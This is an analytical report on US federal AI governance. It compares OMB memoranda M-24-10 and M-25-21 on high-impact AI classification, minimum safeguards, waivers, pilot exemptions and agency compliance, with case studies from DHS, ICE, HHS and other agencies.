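OPM's chief information officer defended the memo by saying agencies had been "overly cautious". Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, wrote that many agencies treated any AI in hiring as high-impact, partly because a human resources employee who tries something new risks the blame while others get the benefit. His example was AI that highlights relevant lines in a résumé, which supports a decision without becoming its basis. The example is convincing, but AI that recommends whom to reject is a much harder case.

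Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that AI could summarize and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who is hired, without the safeguards applying. He and OPM agree that a high-impact label does not forbid a use, but they disagree about when an agency must apply the safeguards.

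An error at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) illustrates the risk. In fall 2025, the agency used AI to find recruits who were already law enforcement officers and so needed only a four-week online course, according to The Independent. The tool selected everyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including people who had written that they hoped to become one. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, told The Daily Beast that the error affected about 200 of 12,000 hires and that nobody began enforcement duties without appropriate training (*ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*).

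ICE later reported a résumé-screening tool, started in January 2026, that scored candidates. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* could not establish whether it was the same tool. ICE labeled the newly reported tool high-impact and had retired it by July, the month before OPM issued its memo.

### How many uses agencies put in each category

Agencies put more uses in the high-impact category in 2025 than in the two earlier categories in 2024, but their share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. The 2024 figures below come from OMB's final count, and the 2025 figures come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is based on OMB's data.

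| Agency | Rights- or safety-impacting uses, 2024 | High-impact uses, 2025 | High-impact share of the agency's 2025 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 124 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 34 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 3 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 4 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All reporting agencies | 351 | 445 | 12.3% |

Some earlier reports give lower figures for 2024. For example, MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports 227 uses in the two categories because it predates OMB's January 2025 update.

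NASA's new reporting of research projects explains part of the fall. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Agencies' relabeling of existing uses explains less. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the two inventories, agencies kept 175 in the stricter category, removed 32 and added eight. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, such as AI that helps sort threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

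Beyond the 445 high-impact uses, agencies presumed another 110 to be high-impact but determined that they were not, about one for every four high-impact uses. OMB's 2024 summary has no equivalent figure, so it is unclear whether agencies rebut the presumption more often than before.

The 2025 total may also be too low, because some agencies did not initially classify their uses. The Commerce Department's inventory omitted the classification, and the Labor Department added risk labels only around the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards. FedScoop reported that Labor then identified one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

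### Disputed labels

HHS listed more AI uses than any other agency in 2025, but classified only two as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that she was surprised, since the definition of high-impact covers human health and safety. The low count does not prove that HHS misclassified anything, but some individual decisions are open to question.

One involves a Palantir tool that extracts information about parents separated from their children at the border. HHS called it safety-impacting in 2024 but decided in 2025 that it was not high-impact because it only extracts data and checks whether records are complete. HHS gave a similar reason for a tool that processes reports about the safety of children released from its care. The 2024 inventory listed a very similar tool that also recommended which reports to handle first, but the 2025 entry doesn't mention this function.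 The new label is easier to defend if HHS dropped it. But if the tool still affects which reports staff see first, it could determine how soon someone helps a child in danger.

FedScoop found that DHS exempted 46 active uses in January 2026, nearly as many as the 51 it labeled high-impact. They included ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS said the tool only produces standardized addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision. That is plausible if officers check an address against other evidence before acting on it, but much less so if they go there without checking.

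DHS changed several labels in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. It exempted a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, explaining that it works as an advanced search tool. Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, also exempted a mobile identity tool for travelers, but gave no reason and deleted the information it had published about the tool's safeguards. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each determination unless law or government-wide policy prevents it. In the same update, DHS added the high-impact label to an airport security agency's screening tool.

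## Applying the safeguards or waiving them

When an AI use is high-impact, the agency must apply the minimum practices, rely on a permitted exception or stop using the AI. M-24-10 had nine practices for all rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, plus six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has seven for all high-impact AI: testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and feedback.

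### The two lists of practices

| Practice in M-24-10 | Applied to | Closest match in M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Both categories | Impact assessment, now with a cost analysis and a signed acceptance of risk |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Both categories | Pre-deployment testing |
| Independent evaluation | Both categories | A review within the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Both categories | Ongoing monitoring |
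| Human review of risks at least once a year | Both categories | Periodic human review, as part of monitoring |
| Reducing newly found risks | Both categories | Part of monitoring |
| Training for operators | Both categories | Training for operators |
| Human oversight | Both categories | Human oversight |
| Public notice in plain language | Both categories | None |
| Testing for and reducing disparities between groups | Rights-impacting only | None |
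| Consulting affected communities and the public | Rights-impacting only | A way for users and the public to give feedback |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights-impacting only | Partly covered by monitoring |
| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Rights-impacting only | None |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting only | Human review and appeal |
| Choice to opt out in favor of a human | Rights-impacting only | None |

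Vought reduced the list from 15 practices to seven partly by merging several of Young's, so he dropped fewer than eight. He also extended the appeals and feedback practices to AI that affects only safety.

M-25-21 loosened some of the practices it kept. Under M-24-10, agencies were not supposed to use an AI system unless test results showed that it would deliver its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. M-25-21 requires testing and a plan for reducing risks, but sets no standard for the results. M-24-10 also required new real-world tests at least once a year, whereas M-25-21 lets each agency set its own schedule.

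M-25-21 also drops M-24-10's rule that agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks. An agency must still stop using high-impact AI if it cannot properly reduce the risks. It must now summarize the direct costs and any expected savings instead of showing that the benefits justify the remaining risks, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

### A fraud detector under both lists

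Suppose a benefits agency runs an AI fraud detector on 100,000 claims and suspends payment on every flagged claim until a caseworker has reviewed it. The flag alone stops the payment, so it is a principal basis for a decision about benefits, and the safeguards apply under both memoranda. The claimants belong to two ethnic groups, and the detector makes more mistakes with one of them.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
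|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 760 | 760 | 1,520 |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 1% | 4% | 1.6% |

The detector classifies 97.5% of claims correctly overall, but an honest claimant in group B is four times as likely as one in group A to have a payment suspended.

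M-24-10 would have required that comparison. The agency would also have had to check whether other data acted as a proxy for ethnicity. Suppose frequent changes of address were a proxy, and removing them from the data cut group B's error rate to 2%. The agency would wrongly suspend 380 fewer payments but miss another 100 fraudulent claims. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, so the agency would have had a strong reason to accept this trade-off. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have had to stop using the detector for decisions, as far as other law allowed.

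The agency would also have had to notify claimants when the AI led to an adverse decision, tell them how to contact the agency, and inform them of any right to appeal. It could have delayed the notice during an active criminal investigation. It would not have had to let claimants opt out, because M-24-10 exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. M-25-21 dropped the opt-out requirement, but this makes no difference to this detector.

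Under M-25-21, the agency would be allowed to report only the overall error rate of 1.6%. It would have to describe any information about legally protected groups in its data and any steps it planned to take against expected discrimination. It would also have to monitor for possible violations of civil rights law. Doing this well would mean comparing the groups, but the memorandum doesn't require the comparison, and an agency that skips it may never discover the gap.

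The cost analysis would favor the detector. If each fraudulent claim is worth $1,000, the 4,000 it catches are worth $4 million. Reviewing all 5,520 flagged claims at $50 each would cost $276,000.

The 1,520 honest claimants should still have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. But M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to tell them that AI flagged their claims. Other law may entitle them to be told that their payments have stopped, but they would find it harder to challenge the AI's mistake without knowing that AI was involved.

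### Waivers, extensions and pilots

Both memoranda let a chief AI officer waive one or more practices for a particular AI use. The officer must find that applying the practice would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The finding must be in writing and be based on a risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer may not delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, unless law or government-wide policy prevents this.

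Vought kept M-24-10's "unacceptable impediment" ground for waivers and its requirement that agencies disclose waivers publicly, but two commentaries describe these provisions as changes. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, describes the ground as broader than the earlier standard. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) describes the public disclosure of waivers as new.

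The memoranda differ more in their other exceptions. M-24-10 let an agency ask OMB for an extension of up to one year if a use could not feasibly meet the deadline. The agency had to apply before 15 October 2024 and explain how it would limit the risks in the meantime and eventually comply. OMB would not renew an extension.

M-25-21 has no extensions but exempts pilot programs of limited scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and the agency must track the certifications centrally. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-24-10 also encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, but it had no general exemption for them. Its exclusions covered controlled tests and evaluations of products an agency was considering buying.

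The pilot exemption is useful because an agency often needs a small trial to learn how a system performs. But M-25-21 doesn't say how large or long a pilot may be, and it doesn't require agencies to report each pilot to OMB, though they must report each waiver. If the benefits agency tried its fraud detector on 5,000 claims, it could wrongly suspend about 76 payments before completing an impact assessment.

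### The December 2024 deadline

Under M-24-10, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* counted 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses as of 16 December, and reported that OMB had granted extensions for 206 uses by then. If all 206 were among the 227, about nine in ten had an extension. The true share may have been lower, because the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* gave a final count of 351.

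Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. When deciding on these requests, OMB considered the agencies' reasons, their interim protections and whether switching off the AI could interrupt critical services.

Many uses with extensions must already have had some safeguards. Martorana (2025), writing in *AI in Action* as federal chief information officer, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. Martorana also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", though it had granted 206.

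### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they had applied its practices. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. This gave agencies with extensions under M-24-10 at least four more months.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results varied widely.

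| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | Said it had applied every required practice |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
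| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met every requirement for its one high-impact use in operation |
| Energy | Relabeled its two high-impact uses in operation as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had published no updated inventory |

These are mostly the agencies' own accounts, and NASA's inventory contradicted the agency's statement. But the Agriculture Department's inspector general reviewed the department's AI and found, in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026), that it had not fully implemented governance and cybersecurity controls. The department also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

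Staffing may make the department's problem harder to fix, according to one of its IT officials in October (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). M-25-21 requires human oversight "suitable for" each high-impact use, which doesn't always mean a person must approve every output. But it has no exemption for staff shortages, so an agency that cannot provide suitable oversight would have to get a waiver or stop using the AI.

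DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. In January, it had reported that ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before finishing the impact assessment, according to FedScoop. The July update filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, but FedScoop found other problems:

- ICE moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The tool had been in operation since September 2025.
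- ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, about a year before the public inventory listed it as in operation.
- The Transportation Security Administration put a high-impact screening tool into operation in June 2026 and marked the appeals requirement as not applicable.

The license plate tool might now qualify for the pilot exemption, although after ten months the program is hard to call limited in duration. Even if it qualifies, ICE should have applied the safeguards where practicable.

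### Uses that agencies stopped or excused

The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any AI use that fell short of federal standards, and NASA said it had removed such uses. FedScoop did not identify any of them.

The reasons for two other withdrawals are less clear, because DHS did not publicly link either to the safeguards. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool for finding people in distress in the water.

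Agencies have rarely reported waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department's chief AI officer waived the independent review, even though the department had labeled the tool not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver.

More waivers may follow, but several agencies expect few or none. The Labor Department and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., said in their compliance plans that they did not expect any, according to Langevin. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances," the National Law Review reported. Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by relabeling a use or calling it a pilot, so the low number of waivers does not prove good compliance.

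### Homeland Security's new directive

DHS also has its own AI rules, and in October 2026 it released a revised directive that had taken effect in September. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behavior. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

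Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a ban without an independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. He added that the directive requires no notice to Congress or the public and sets no expiration date for waivers. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the consistency condition would restrain the officer much. She expected that any competent chief AI officer could explain away a conflict with other policies.

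The condition does preserve the limits in M-25-21, because that memorandum is government-wide policy. To waive a minimum practice, DHS's chief AI officer must still meet one of the two grounds, report to OMB and publish a summary. But the bans in the directive are the department's own rules, and M-25-21 doesn't require DHS to report or publish a waiver of them. Section 7224(b) required the department to issue AI policies but did not specify whether officials could waive them.

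The only official response that Wilkinson reported came from an ICE spokesperson, who was asked about a $125 million contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services that would let ICE monitor a million people. The spokesperson said ICE would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive. That doesn't answer the objection, since the chief AI officer could make a use consistent with the directive by waiving the relevant ban.

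### Continuity or weaker protection

Brookings sees M-25-21 mainly as a continuation of Biden's policy. It notes that agencies must still test high-impact AI, assess its impact, monitor it and allow for human intervention, and it expects their earlier investments in AI experts and oversight to remain useful. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology likewise told FedScoop that M-25-21 had kept many of the earlier practices. He argued that agencies had therefore been preparing since March 2024 and had little excuse for missing the deadline.

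Langevin argues that the new memorandum moves from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterward. The fraud detector example supports her view, because the group comparison would have revealed the problem before anyone lost a payment, while an appeal helps only after the harm. The Brookings article makes a convincing case for continuity in the procedures, but its case is much weaker for protection against discrimination. It doesn't discuss the loss of group testing, individual notice or the opt-out.

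The practical loss is harder to measure because M-24-10's safeguards had been mandatory for only four months when Vought replaced them, and OMB had given agencies more time to comply for many uses. Many people affected by federal AI had probably not yet received the protections that M-25-21 took away.

Langevin also argues that M-25-21 relies too heavily on agencies to design their own safeguards. She expects well-funded agencies to cope better than small ones, and notes that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025. The Agriculture Department's difficulties fit her argument. But resources alone don't explain the results. Langevin credits DHS with central AI governance and detailed inventories, yet DHS was months late. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even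 minimal transparency standards.

Uneven compliance also predates M-25-21. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies. But OMB has a smaller role in individual exceptions under M-25-21. Agencies approve their own pilots, whereas OMB decided whether to grant extensions under M-24-10. OMB can still demand an agency's records, but FedScoop's reports on the April deadline describe no case of OMB ordering an agency to stop using an AI system.
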